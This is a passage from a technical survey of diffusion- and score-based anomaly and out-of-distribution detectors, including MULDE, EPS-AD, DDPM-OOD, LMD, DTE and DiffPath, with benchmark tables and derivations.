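Spatial-MSMA found 83% of the lesions with very few false regions. GradCAM-MSMA, which estimates location after the norms have been added up, did about as badly as the autoencoder. The difference is good evidence for keeping location information from the start.

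The absolute numbers are too optimistic for clinical use. For every scan and method, the researchers chose the threshold that best matched the true lesions, but a clinic wouldn't know where those are. They also made the simulated lesions 1.5 times as intense and didn't test any real ones. Choosing a threshold this way requires a lesion, so the results don't show how often the method would flag something in a healthy brain.

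The counting method probably also helps Spatial-MSMA. A flagged region counts as correct if it overlaps a lesion by even one voxel, and Spatial-MSMA tends to mark too large an area. Methods that compare the scan with a reconstruction voxel by voxel are likely to produce many small specks, each of which counts as a false region. On mean surface distance, which measures how far the true lesion surfaces lie from the predicted ones, Spatial-MSMA leads restoration by 0.58, with standard errors of 0.43 and 0.36.

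### A log-density for video

Video anomaly detectors train on ordinary footage and look for events such as a fight or a car on a footpath. In *MULDE*, Micorek, Possegger and colleagues (2024) converted video into feature vectors with existing networks and learned their density with denoising score matching, but their own network outputs a single number, f(x, σ), which approximates −log p(x; σ). The gradient of f is needed only during training.

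They had two reasons for preferring a scalar network. The first, which Zhai and colleagues had noted in 2016, is that the score vanishes at low points of the density, where anomalies may lie, as well as at peaks. They illustrate this with a mixture of four Gaussians in the plane, where some low points and peaks have similar gradient norms across a range of noise levels.

For example, if the data come from two equal Gaussians centred on −5 and 5, with standard deviation 1, the score halfway between them is zero at every noise level, by symmetry. The log-density there is 11.8 nats lower than at the peaks, so f can detect the gap. In high dimensions the gap has to be wider for f to detect it, because the log-density of ordinary points also varies. For a Gaussian in 512 dimensions, its standard deviation is about 16 nats. But f can still detect the gap if the clusters are far enough apart, whereas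 the score at the midpoint is zero whatever the distance.

The second reason is that a network with a vector output may learn a vector field that is not the gradient of any function, while differentiating f always gives a gradient. Zhai and colleagues' energy model had the same property, at a single noise level. The drawback is that training has to differentiate the network twice, which rules out some common components, such as the ReLU activation function.

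The loss is

E[ σ²‖∇f(x̃, σ) − (x̃ − x)/σ²‖² + β f(x, σ)² ],

with σ drawn at random between 0.001 and 1. The first term is ordinary denoising score matching with the sign reversed. At test time, MULDE computes f at 16 noise levels and passes the 16 values to a Gaussian mixture fitted to normal data. The mixture can therefore also flag inputs whose density is unusually high. On one benchmark, ShanghaiTech, single noise levels worked best in the middle of the range, and the mixture did slightly better than the best of them.

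Matching gradients determines f only up to a constant, which can differ between noise levels. Micorek and colleagues argue that such differences make the levels harder to combine, and they include the second term, weighted by β, to address this. This explanation is doubtful, since a Gaussian mixture can adjust to a fixed shift at each level by moving its centres. The term also pushes the values of all normal examples towards zero, and so towards each other, which may be why it helps.

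Learning f instead of the score still leaves the method insensitive to cluster weights, the problem Wenliang and Kanagawa described. The difference in f between two clusters is the integral of its gradient along a path between them, and the loss doesn't constrain that gradient where there are no noisy training data.

The table gives frame-level AUROCs, with one threshold for all the videos in a benchmark. The MSMA results come from a reimplementation on the same features. "Objects" means the features describe each detected person or object, and "frames" means they describe short sequences of whole frames.

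| Benchmark | MSMA | MULDE, β = 0 | MULDE, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ped2, objects | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Avenue, objects | 0.902 | 0.931 | 0.943 |
| ShanghaiTech, objects | 0.841 | 0.864 | 0.867 |
| ShanghaiTech, frames | 0.767 | 0.784 | 0.813 |
| UCF-Crime, frames | 0.645 | 0.759 | 0.785 |
| UBnormal, frames | 0.703 | 0.713 | 0.728 |

On every benchmark, MULDE with β = 0.1 had the highest AUROC of the methods compared. The results with β = 0 are the fairest test of the log-density against the gradient norm, because the extra term that β weights is a separate idea and Micorek and colleagues chose its weight using results on these benchmarks. With β = 0, MULDE's AUROC was still higher than MSMA's on every benchmark, by 0.114 on UCF-Crime and by less than 0.03 on the others.

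Even this gap arises mostly when frames from different videos are compared. Averaging the AUROCs computed within each UCF-Crime video gives 0.834 for MSMA and 0.848 for MULDE with β = 0. The gradient norm therefore ranked frames within a video nearly as well as the log-density did, but its usual level seems to have varied more between videos.

Density works here even though it failed badly on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The inputs here are features from pretrained networks that describe things like pose, speed and object type, so smoothness and contrast should matter less than they do for raw pixels. MULDE can only detect an anomaly if the features differ from normal ones. MULDE adds less than a millisecond per feature vector, compared with 130 milliseconds for the larger feature extractor.

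### Score vectors of adversarial images

An adversarial image is a normal image with a small change that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. An attack with a budget of 4/255 can change each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is hard to see. The simplest attack, FGSM, takes one step along the sign of the gradient of the classifier's loss. PGD and BIM take several smaller steps, and AutoAttack combines several attacks.

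Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, first looked at score norms at single noise levels. Adversarial images usually had longer scores than natural ones, but the two groups overlapped heavily at every level. They proposed averaging the score vectors over many noise levels:

S(x) = E[ ∇ log p_t(x_t) ], with t uniform between 0 and a maximum T*.

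Here x_t is a noised copy of the image at step t of a diffusion model. They used the first 20 of 1,000 steps for CIFAR-10 and the first 50 for ImageNet, so the noise is weak.

Averaging vectors has an effect that averaging lengths doesn't. Suppose the data are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation τ, and an attack adds a change e to the image x. The score of one noised copy is

−(x + e + σz)/(τ² + σ²),

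where z is the added noise. Over many copies the z terms cancel, and the average tends to −c(x + e), where c is the average of 1/(τ² + σ²). The change e remains as a shift in a particular direction. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for the diffusion process. If the detector averaged the norms instead, the noise would contribute to each of them and wouldn't cancel.

Their simpler detection statistic is the length of S(x). The second, called EPS-AD, compares the whole vector with those of n natural images. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of points that depends on a similarity function k:

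MMD² = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ k(S(xᵢ), S(xⱼ)) − (2/n) Σᵢ k(S(xᵢ), S(y)) + k(S(y), S(y)).

With the kernel EPS-AD uses, only the middle term varies between test images, so EPS-AD measures how similar a test image's vector S(y) is, on average, to the vectors of natural images. MMD is also the usual choice for testing whole sets of images for attacks, according to *USAD* (2026).

These are AUROCs for attacks on an ImageNet classifier. FGSM-ℓ2 is a version of FGSM that limits the total length of the change.

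| Attack and budget | Single score norm | Length of S(x) | EPS-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 4/255 | 0.983 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| BIM, 4/255 | 0.721 | 0.922 | 1.000 |
| FGSM-ℓ2, 4/255 | 0.883 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| AutoAttack, 4/255 | 0.915 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| FGSM, 1/255 | 0.565 | 0.694 | 0.998 |
| PGD, 1/255 | 0.535 | 0.615 | 0.964 |
| AutoAttack, 1/255 | 0.535 | 0.611 | 0.994 |

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255, even the single norm reached at least 0.967, which left little room for improvement. EPS-AD and the norms differ most on the weakest ImageNet attacks, where the norms are not far above chance but EPS-AD still detects nearly all of the attacks.

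This may not be due to the direction of the score alone, because EPS-AD's similarity function also contains a neural network. Zhang and colleagues trained that network on 10,000 natural images and 20,000 adversarial ones, made with FGSM and FGSM-ℓ2 at a perturbation budget of 1/255. The length of S(x) involves no such training. EPS-AD therefore doesn't meet the unsupervised definition of the task, although it generalizes to attacks that were not in its training set.

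Training on attacks isn't enough by itself, either. When Zhang and colleagues gave the same kind of detector raw images instead of S(x), its AUROC on ImageNet fell to about 0.71. Leaving out the added noise had a much smaller effect, lowering the AUROC for PGD at 1/255 from 0.964 to 0.927, so most of the improvement over raw images came from using score vectors rather than from adding noise.

Although EPS-AD averages over steps, its performance depends strongly on the maximum step T*. For FGSM-ℓ2 on ImageNet, it scored 0.691 with ten steps, 0.992 with 20 and 1.000 with 50. With a single step, the length of S(x) had an AUROC of 0.225, so the adversarial images tended to have shorter vectors. The chosen values of T* were the ones that did best in tests on this attack.

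EPS-AD seems to detect the attack's pixel pattern more than a mismatch with the training data. With a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, it detected attacks on CIFAR-10 images with AUROCs between 0.966 and 0.999 at a budget of 2/255, about as well as with a model trained on CIFAR-10. It separated natural images from altered ones even though every CIFAR-10 image is OOD for the ImageNet model. MSMA's perfect results on badly resized photographs may have had a similar cause.

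An attacker who knows about the detector can try to fool both it and the classifier. Zhang and colleagues tested an attack that both raises the classifier's loss and lowers the MMD. With the strongest emphasis on the MMD, the detector's AUROC fell from 1.000 to 0.915, but the attack fooled the classifier only 4% of the time, down from 96%. Their iterative attacks took five steps by default, so an attack with more steps might do better. Newer attacks use generative models to produce more natural changes, which *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (2024) describes as harder for existing detectors to catch.

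### The cost of keeping the whole score

A detector could keep the whole score vector at every noise level if location and direction are useful, but that vector has as many entries as the input. An auxiliary density model fitted to it would have to learn a distribution in thousands of dimensions. MSMA avoids this problem by keeping only ten numbers.

Spatial-MSMA keeps the problem small by treating each patch separately and using one density model for all of them. It still discards the direction of the score within a patch. The same approach could work for GNSM, whose network gives a separate score for every column of a table. A norm for each column would show which entry is unusual, and one odd value would be less likely to be masked by 50 ordinary ones.

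MULDE uses the log-density instead of the score vector's length or direction. Within individual videos, it performs only modestly better than MSMA, which uses the length. This suggests that keeping only the length discards little useful information in that setting.

Direction is harder to use without examples of anomalies. Each adversarial image has its own change e, so the score vectors of attacked images don't all shift the same way. With a plain Gaussian kernel, the shift affects the comparison only by adding distance from the natural vectors. EPS-AD's network can learn what the shifts have in common, but only because it is trained on attacks. A fair test of direction would fit the comparison to the vectors of natural images alone. Zhang and colleagues leave training the kernel on a general public dataset to future work.

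## Denoising error, reconstruction and estimated noise level

MSMA and its successors start from the score. Other detectors use a diffusion model to restore an image, or a network trained to estimate how much noise an input contains, and their papers describe these methods in terms of reconstruction error and distance instead of gradients. Some of these quantities are the score multiplied by a scale factor. Others are only loosely related to it, and for those the choice of distance measure can matter more than the network.

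### One denoising step

By Tweedie's formula, denoising a clean image once leaves the residual

x − D(x, σ) = −σ²s(x, σ).

The length of the denoising residual divided by σ is the scaled score norm. MSMA appears to compute this norm on clean inputs, so it could equally be described as a reconstruction-error detector with ten denoising strengths.

Most reconstruction detectors add noise σz to the image first, where z is standard Gaussian noise. The error against the original image is then

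D(x + σz, σ) − x = σz + σ²s(x + σz, σ) = σ(z − ε),

where ε is the network's noise prediction at x + σz. The error is σ times the difference between the noise that went in and the noise that the network predicted. Its squared length is, apart from a factor, the training loss on this one image.

### The likelihood bound

Adding up this loss over noise levels gives the likelihood. To see why, compare the distribution of noisy copies of one image x with the distribution of noisy data, and let K(σ) be the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, the average log-ratio of the two densities at the noisy copies. At the point x + σz, the gradients of the two log-densities are −z/σ and −ε/σ. As the noise variance σ² grows, K falls at half the average squared difference between these gradients. Per unit of σ, this is

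dK/dσ = −(1/σ) E‖z − ε‖².

With very wide noise the two distributions are almost the same, and K is close to zero. With very narrow noise, K is −log p(x) plus a term that is the same for every image. Integrating from narrow to wide noise gives

−log p(x) ≈ ∫ (1/σ) E‖z − ε(x + σz, σ)‖² dσ + constant.

This holds for the exact denoiser. When a trained network replaces it, the right-hand side is an upper bound on the generative model's negative log-likelihood. Heng and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.091 with this bound on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

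So the bound ranks images by how hard they are to denoise. Smooth images are easy, because almost anything that changes quickly from pixel to pixel must be noise. A network trained on CIFAR-10 can therefore restore a noisy house number more accurately than a noisy frog, even though it has never seen a house number.

### Why the score norm can still separate them

A Gaussian makes the relation between the likelihood and the score norm exact. Suppose that the data have standard deviation τ along some direction and that the input lies at distance x from the mean along it. Write

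c = σ²x²/(σ² + τ²)².

Averaged over the added noise, this direction contributes

- c to the squared scaled score norm of the clean input,
- c + σ⁴/(σ² + τ²)² to that of the noisy input,
- c + τ⁴/(σ² + τ²)² to the squared denoising error ‖z − ε‖².

Only c depends on the input, so all three statistics rank inputs in the same order on average. Integrating c/σ over all noise levels gives x²/(2τ²), the part of −log p(x) that depends on the input. MSMA's noise levels are evenly spaced in log σ, so for Gaussian data the sum of its squared norms would be roughly proportional to the negative log-likelihood, again up to a constant. A detector that flagged only large sums would fail on SVHN just as the likelihood does.

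For example, let τ and σ both be 0.1, and let the OOD inputs have a spread of only 0.02 along the same direction.

| Average contribution of one direction | In-distribution | Smoother OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Squared scaled norm, clean input | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Squared scaled norm, noisy input | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Squared denoising error | 0.50 | 0.26 |

Over 1,000 such directions, the squared norm of a clean input is 250 ± 11 for in-distribution data and about 10 for the OOD inputs. These values separate the two groups perfectly, but a rule that treats small values as normal would accept the OOD inputs and reject the in-distribution data. MSMA's auxiliary density model flags the OOD inputs because none of the in-distribution images it was trained on has a value near 10.

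This suggests that much of the advantage of score norms on this pair comes from testing both tails. Dauncey and colleagues' result is consistent with this: their two-sided typicality test on a diffusion model reached about 0.9 without using score norms. MSMA did better, perhaps because it also uses the pattern of norms across noise levels.

Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, plotted both statistics for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and the score norms were indeed lower for SVHN. They object to score norms for this reason, since the order can change with the dataset and the noise level, and argue that denoising error avoids the problem. Their argument starts from an identity that follows from the integral above. For data from p, with D_p the exact denoiser for p and D_q the exact denoiser for another distribution q,

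KL(p ‖ q) = ∫ [ MSE(D_q) − MSE(D_p) ] σ⁻³ dσ,

where both mean squared errors refer to data from p. They conclude that OOD inputs have a larger denoising error than in-distribution inputs, on average.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the identity relates the errors of two denoisers on the same data, and a detector relies on how one denoiser's error differs between in-distribution and OOD data. In the example above, the in-distribution denoiser has an error of 0.26 on the smoother OOD inputs. This is higher than the 0.04 of a denoiser made for those inputs, as the identity requires, but lower than the in-distribution denoiser's error of 0.50 on its own data. The AUROC of 0.091 is a real example of this problem, because the likelihood bound is a weighted sum of denoising errors.

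Shoushtari and colleagues are right that the order of the norms is unstable, and added noise is one possible cause. The exact ε is the average of z given the noisy input, so over in-distribution data the averages of ‖ε‖² and ‖z − ε‖² add up to d. A Gaussian's denoiser shrinks every input by the same factors, but a network trained on photographs can adjust to the input and remove nearly all the noise from smooth regions. For a smooth image, ‖z − ε‖ is then close to zero and ‖ε‖ is close to √d. Such an image can therefore have an unusually small score norm when clean and an unusually large one when noisy.

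### Reconstruction from many depths

At high noise levels, a single denoising step produces a blurry image because it averages over all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. A diffusion model's sampler takes many small steps to produce a sharp image. Each step evaluates the network at a point that depends on all the earlier steps, so the final error can't be computed from a single score. If the sampler is exact and adds fresh noise at each step, its expected squared error on in-distribution data is twice that of the single step, because the original and the reconstruction are independent draws from the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. This rule does not apply to OOD inputs.

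Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, used the sampler to fix a problem with autoencoders. An autoencoder squeezes an image through a narrow layer and tries to rebuild it. If the layer is too narrow, even in-distribution images come out badly, and if it is too wide, the network copies everything. The right width depends on the pair of datasets. In a diffusion model the added noise plays the part of the narrow layer, and one trained network can handle every amount of it. Their detector, DDPM-OOD, works as follows:

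1. Add noise to the image at 100 depths, evenly spaced from step 10 to step 1,000 of the diffusion process.
2. From each depth, run the model back to a clean image with a fast sampler that covers the whole process in 100 steps.
3. Measure the distance from each reconstruction to the original in two ways, by mean squared error and by LPIPS, which compares the features that an image-recognition network computes for the two images.
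4. Standardize each of the 200 distances with its mean and standard deviation on in-distribution validation images, and average them.

With a model trained on SVHN, reconstructions of SVHN images still resembled the originals after 500 to 600 steps of noise, while reconstructions of other images began to look different after 100 steps. Beyond about 700 steps, so little of the input was left that the model mostly generated new images.

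The table gives AUROCs for each distance alone and for both together.

| In-distribution vs OOD | Squared error | LPIPS | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.402 | 0.985 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.703 | 0.505 | 0.685 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.923 | 0.990 |
| SVHN vs CelebA | 0.997 | 0.875 | 0.996 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 0.863 | 0.983 | 0.990 |
| CelebA vs SVHN | 0.775 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
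| FashionMNIST vs MNIST | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.974 |

Squared error does worse than chance on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, as expected from the likelihood bound. The average of standardized distances is a one-sided statistic, so it accepts images that the model reconstructs unusually well. An ordinary autoencoder with squared error scored 0.032 on this pair.

Graham and colleagues also tried replacing the average with a Gaussian mixture and with a one-class support vector machine, both of which can flag unusually small distances. Neither beat the average on any of 15 pairs, and they suspect overfitting to noisy distances. This seems to count against the two-sided explanation, but they ran the comparison only with LPIPS included, which already puts SVHN on the correct side. A two-sided test on squared error alone would check the explanation more directly.

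DDPM-OOD beat the strongest competing method on 13 of the 15 pairs. That method, Density of States Estimation, fits a density to several statistics of a Glow model. Eight of the pairs used mirrored or upside-down copies of the in-distribution images. DDPM-OOD got 0.933 on upside-down CelebA faces and 0.632 on upside-down CIFAR-10 images. Its 0.505 on CIFAR-10 images mirrored left to right is hardly a failure, because the mirrored images fit the dataset as well as the originals do.

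They also trained a model on each of six kinds of medical image, such as chest X-rays and head scans, and tested each model against the other five kinds. The lowest AUROC was 0.993. A person can easily tell a hand from a head, but Density of States Estimation got only 0.765 with small chest X-rays as the in-distribution data.

The full procedure needs 5,050 network evaluations per image. Cutting the reconstructions to 25 reduces this to 1,225 and lowers the AUROC by 0.006 on average. Cutting them to 13 reduces it to 637, with an average AUROC 0.015 below that of the full procedure. Heng and colleagues list 350 evaluations for the version they re-ran. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.390, close to the original result for squared error alone, so their version may not have used LPIPS.

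### Masking and inpainting

Noise is not the only way to remove information from an image. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting*, blank out parts of the image and let the diffusion model fill them in. They call the method Lift, Map, Detect (LMD):

1. Divide the image into an 8 × 8 grid and blank out half of the squares in a checkerboard pattern.
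2. Start from pure noise and denoise step by step. After each step, overwrite the visible squares with a copy of the original, noised to the current level, so that the model has to fill the gaps to match.
3. Measure the LPIPS distance between the original and the result.
4. Repeat this ten times, swapping the blank and visible squares each time, and take the median distance.

An ordinary diffusion model can inpaint without special training. The size of the holes matters more for some datasets than others. On MNIST against KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, the 8 × 8 checkerboard gave 0.984, but one large hole in the middle gave 0.479, probably because too little of the character remained for the model to restore it. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the large hole still gave 0.978.

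LMD's average AUROC over 12 dataset pairs was 0.907, the highest of the eight methods compared. It reached 0.992 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.985 on CIFAR-100 against SVHN. With SVHN as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution data, it scored 0.914, below the 0.974 achieved using the diffusion model's plain likelihood.

Liu and colleagues also tried three other distances. One was SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and another used SimCLRv2, a network that learned its image features without labels.

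| Distance | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | KMNIST vs MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.155 | 0.548 | 0.835 |
| SSIM | 0.329 | 0.624 | 0.922 |
| LPIPS | 0.992 | 0.607 | 0.978 |
| SimCLRv2 features | 0.970 | 0.713 | 0.920 |

As with DDPM-OOD, squared error wrongly ranks SVHN as more in-distribution than CIFAR-10. Artefacts almost hide the digits in the inpainted house numbers, yet the pixel values are closer to the originals than in the inpainted CIFAR-10 images. A missing piece of a CIFAR-10 photograph can contain a strong edge or a patch of fur that can't be predicted from the rest of the image, and a wrong guess there produces a large squared error. LPIPS rescales the features before comparing them, which is probably why faint artefacts on a plain background can increase the LPIPS distance more than a wrong guess in a busy one.

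Both detectors therefore depend on a second network for their success on this pair. This is the recognition network behind LPIPS, which learned from a large outside collection of photographs, so neither detector relies on in-distribution data alone. Liu and colleagues included a baseline that uses pretrained features without a diffusion model and measures how far an image's features lie from those of the in-distribution images. It scored 0.888 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.806 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the latter far above LMD's 0.607. Its average over the 12 pairs was lower, at 0.821, so the diffusion model seems to add something. Filling the holes by a crude rule, such as averaging the neighbouring squares, while keeping LPIPS would show how much.

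Adding noise to the images instead of masking parts of them made little difference on the colour images. Liu and colleagues noised each image to step 500 of 1,000, denoised it, and again took the median LPIPS distance over ten attempts. This gave 0.976 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.600 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. On FashionMNIST against MNIST it gave 0.941, clearly worse than the 0.992 from inpainting.

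LMD runs ten inpaintings of about 1,000 steps each, which takes about 10,000 network evaluations per image, compared with ten for MSMA. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that LMD is too slow for real-time use and hope for faster samplers.

### Guessing the noise level

A detector can skip the reconstruction if it only has to measure how far an input lies from the data. In *On Diffusion Modeling for Anomaly Detection*, Livernoche, Jain and colleagues (2023) train a network to estimate how much noise a noisy data point contains. At test time the network receives the input without added noise, and a high estimate marks an anomaly. They call this diffusion time estimation (DTE) because the noise level in a diffusion model depends on the time step.

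Suppose first that the dataset consists of a single point and that the input lies at distance r from it. If all noise variances are equally likely beforehand, the probability of σ² given the input is proportional to

σ⁻ᵈ exp(−r²/(2σ²)).

This is an inverse gamma distribution that peaks at σ² = r²/d. The most likely noise level is therefore r/√d, which makes sense because noise of level σ moves a point by about σ√d.

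With a whole dataset, the probability is proportional to a sum of such terms, one for each data point. When σ is small, the nearest point dominates the sum, so r becomes the distance to the nearest neighbour. At larger σ, several points contribute, and Livernoche and colleagues found that averaging r² over the k nearest points works better. The estimated noise level then ranks inputs in the same order as this average. This version of DTE needs no network and is a form of k-nearest-neighbours, one of the oldest anomaly detectors.

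The guess is also related to the score. The probability of σ² given x is proportional to the blurred density p(x; σ), read as a function of the noise level. Blurring obeys the heat equation, from which

∂ log p(x; σ)/∂σ² = ½ ( ‖s(x, σ)‖² + tr ∇s(x, σ) ),

where tr ∇s is the trace of the score Jacobian. At the peak the two terms cancel, so the most likely noise level is one at which the squared length of the score equals minus the trace. MSMA fixes the noise level and measures the length of the score. DTE in effect searches for the level at which that length is what one would expect from noise.

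If the data lie on a smooth surface of k dimensions, the same condition gives σ² = r²/(d − k), where r is now the distance to the surface. A new in-distribution point can lie on the surface and still be far from every training point. Nearest neighbours would wrongly treat such a point as distant, so a network that generalizes well could do better.

DTE is a one-sided detector and shares the likelihood's weakness on smooth images. For Gaussian data with standard deviation τ in each of d dimensions, two independent in-distribution points have an average squared distance of 2dτ². An OOD point with the same mean and a spread of only 0.2τ has an average squared distance of 1.04dτ² from the data, so it looks less noisy than an in-distribution point. Livernoche and colleagues did not test one image collection against another, so DTE's performance on the pixels of CIFAR-10 and SVHN is unknown, though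 I would expect it to have trouble.

The calculation above suggests that it would rank them the wrong way round.

### The network version and the tabular benchmark

Searching for neighbours is slow in large datasets, so Livernoche and colleagues train a small network to estimate the noise level in a single pass. One version predicts the scale of the inverse gamma distribution. The more accurate version divides 300 time steps into seven bins, predicts a probability for each, and uses the probability-weighted average of the bins as the detection statistic. They use the average because the most likely bin was usually the lowest one, even for anomalies. They also found it essential to standardize every variable beforehand, because the same noise would otherwise obscure some variables and barely affect others.

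They tested DTE on the 57 datasets of the anomaly-detection benchmark ADBench. Forty-seven are tables on subjects from medicine to network security, and the other ten contain features that pretrained networks computed from images or text. In the main setting, the detectors train on half of the normal rows and then separate the other half from the anomalies. DTE had a higher average AUROC than every earlier method except k-nearest-neighbours. It also beat reconstruction with a diffusion model, using a small fraction of the computing time. When the training data contained unlabelled anomalies, DTE was competitive but no longer ahead.

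The comparison somewhat favours DTE. Livernoche and colleagues tuned its number of bins and learning rate on all 57 datasets, although with different random seeds from the final runs. For most competing methods, they used the best of the settings published in the original papers.

The seven-bin network scored higher than the version without a network on a table of 39 attributes of celebrity photographs (0.822 against 0.704), but lower on a breast-cancer dataset with nine variables (0.928 against 0.993), so it doesn't simply imitate nearest neighbours.

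To reconstruct each input, the diffusion model in these tests started denoising at step 250 of 1,000 without adding noise first, as though the clean input were already noisy. Its first step therefore followed the score at the clean input. Livernoche and colleagues found this slightly better than adding noise, and suggest that noise can make normal inputs look anomalous. The starting step made a significant difference. Later starts did worse when the training data contained only normal rows, but a start near step 500 was best when it also contained unlabelled anomalies.

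They also compared raw pixels with pretrained features on three image datasets. VisA contains photographs of manufactured objects, some with small flaws. For CIFAR-10 and MNIST, one class served as the anomaly and the others as normal data. VICReg is a method for learning image features without labels.

| Data and representation | Nearest neighbours | DTE, seven bins | Diffusion reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
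| VisA, pixels | 0.754 | 0.645 | 0.579 |
| VisA, VICReg features from ImageNet | 0.837 | 0.819 | 0.831 |
| CIFAR-10, pixels | 0.516 | 0.503 | 0.505 |
| CIFAR-10, classifier features from ImageNet | 0.544 | 0.526 | 0.530 |
| CIFAR-10, VICReg features from CIFAR-10 | 0.790 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
| MNIST, pixels | 0.841 | 0.490 | 0.513 |
| MNIST, classifier features from ImageNet | 0.769 | 0.643 | 0.606 |

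On CIFAR-10 pixels, no method does noticeably better than chance. VICReg features from CIFAR-10 help nearest neighbours far more than they help either diffusion method, but the VICReg network was trained on CIFAR-10, possibly including the class used as the anomaly. On VisA, features learned from other photographs raise the diffusion model's score from 0.579 to 0.831, nearly closing its gap to nearest neighbours.

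## One diffusion model for many datasets: DiffPath

Most of the detectors above need a network trained on the in-distribution data, so each new in-distribution dataset requires another training run. Heng and colleagues asked whether a single diffusion model could work for any in-distribution dataset. Their detector, DiffPath, passes the in-distribution images through the model without retraining it, records a few numbers for each image, and learns which values are normal. The model's own training images, called the base dataset, can differ from both the in-distribution and the OOD images.

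### A path from image to noise

Adding random noise carries an image to a different place every time. A diffusion model also defines a route without randomness. Start at the clean image, let the noise level grow from zero, and move the image according to

dx/dσ = −σ s(x, σ) = ε(x, σ).

This is the probability flow equation, written for a model that doesn't shrink its images. If the starting images follow the base distribution, the moved images at level σ follow the base distribution blurred by noise of that level, even though nobody added any noise to them. At the highest level they are practically Gaussian noise. Image generators run the same equation backwards, from noise to image. A common sampler called DDIM does this in finite steps, and DiffPath uses it in the forward direction:

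x_next = x + h ε(x, σ), where h is the increase in σ.

The noise prediction is therefore the velocity of the image along its path, and Heng and colleagues call the length of this velocity vector the rate of change. Their second quantity is the derivative of the noise prediction along the path. They call it the curvature, loosely, since it is also nonzero on a straight path if the speed changes.

The derivative has two parts. The noise prediction changes because the image moves and because the declared noise level rises. Computing the first part exactly requires products with the network's Jacobian, which roughly doubles the cost. Heng and colleagues write that they keep only the second part, and they list this as a limitation. However, the formula they use is

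( ε(x_{t+Δt}, t + Δt) − ε(x_t, t) ) / Δt,

where x_t and x_{t+Δt} are consecutive points on the path. Both the image and the noise level change between the two terms, so the formula approximates the full derivative. Heng and colleagues also write it as the full derivative, dε/dt, in their conference slides. The limitation does not apply, and the estimate costs no extra network evaluations.

### The detector

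The one-dimensional version, DiffPath-1D, uses the derivative alone:

√( Σₜ ‖∂ε/∂t‖² ).

It works as follows:

1. Move every in-distribution training image along the path and record the noise prediction at each step.
2. Compute the statistic for each image from these predictions.
3. Fit an auxiliary density model to the values. DiffPath-1D uses a kernel density estimate, which places a small Gaussian on each value and adds them up.
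4. Compute the statistic for a test image in the same way, and flag the image if the auxiliary model gives it a low density.

The closest earlier method is MSMA, which also fits a density model to score norms. However, MSMA trains a network for each dataset, and it keeps the norms from different noise levels separate, whereas DiffPath sums them.

On one Nvidia A5000 graphics card, a step takes 0.25 seconds for a batch of 256 images at 32 × 32 pixels. At ten steps per image, setting up the detector with CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take about eight minutes.

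### The theorem

Heng and colleagues motivate their statistics with a theorem about two distributions, φ and ψ. Each moves to noise along its own paths, driven by its own score. Write φₜ and ψₜ for the two distributions at time t of the diffusion process, and s_φ and s_ψ for their scores. In general form, images from φ move with velocity

v_φ = f − ½g² s_φ,

where f describes how the process shrinks images and g sets how fast it adds noise. Both f and g are the same for ψ. The paths conserve probability, which means that

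∂φₜ/∂t = −∇·(φₜ v_φ),

and likewise for ψ. Now differentiate the KL divergence, ∫ φₜ log(φₜ/ψₜ) dx, with respect to t. Inserting the two conservation equations and integrating by parts gives

d/dt KL(φₜ ‖ ψₜ) = E[ (v_φ − v_ψ)·(s_φ − s_ψ) ] = −½g² E‖s_φ − s_ψ‖²,

with the average over φₜ. Integrating from time 0 to the end of the process, T, gives

KL(φ₀ ‖ ψ₀) = ½ ∫ g² E‖s_φ − s_ψ‖² dt + KL(φ_T ‖ ψ_T).

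The last term is practically zero because both distributions end up as the same Gaussian noise. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) gives the identity in this form. *Interpretation and Generalization of Score Matching* (2012) gives the special case without shrinking and with g = 1. The likelihood bound for diffusion models is also based on this special case.

DiffPath works with noise predictions, and ε = −σₜs if σₜ is the standard deviation of the noise at time t. Substituting this into the integral gives

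KL(φ₀ ‖ ψ₀) = ∫ (g²/(2σₜ²)) E‖ε_φ − ε_ψ‖² dt + KL(φ_T ‖ ψ_T).

The printed theorem has g²/(2σₜ) instead. In the appendix, the second-to-last line of the proof multiplies two differences that each contain a factor of 1/σₜ, but the last line keeps only one of them. At σₜ = 0.01, the correct weight is 100 times the printed one. The error does not affect the detector, which does not use the weight.

### One score in place of two

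The theorem compares the scores of two datasets, but DiffPath measures the length of a single score, which is that of a third dataset. Heng and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap, noting that the theorem is not immediately useful without the score of the OOD data. They propose that a single model can stand in for the score of any dataset. As evidence, they show that a model trained on ImageNet turns images from CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA into something close to Gaussian noise, while a model trained on SVHN does so only for an SVHN image.

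But if we use one network for both scores, ε_φ − ε_ψ is zero everywhere, and so is the integral. Both datasets then move with the same velocity, and by the derivation above, the divergence between them stays constant along the path.

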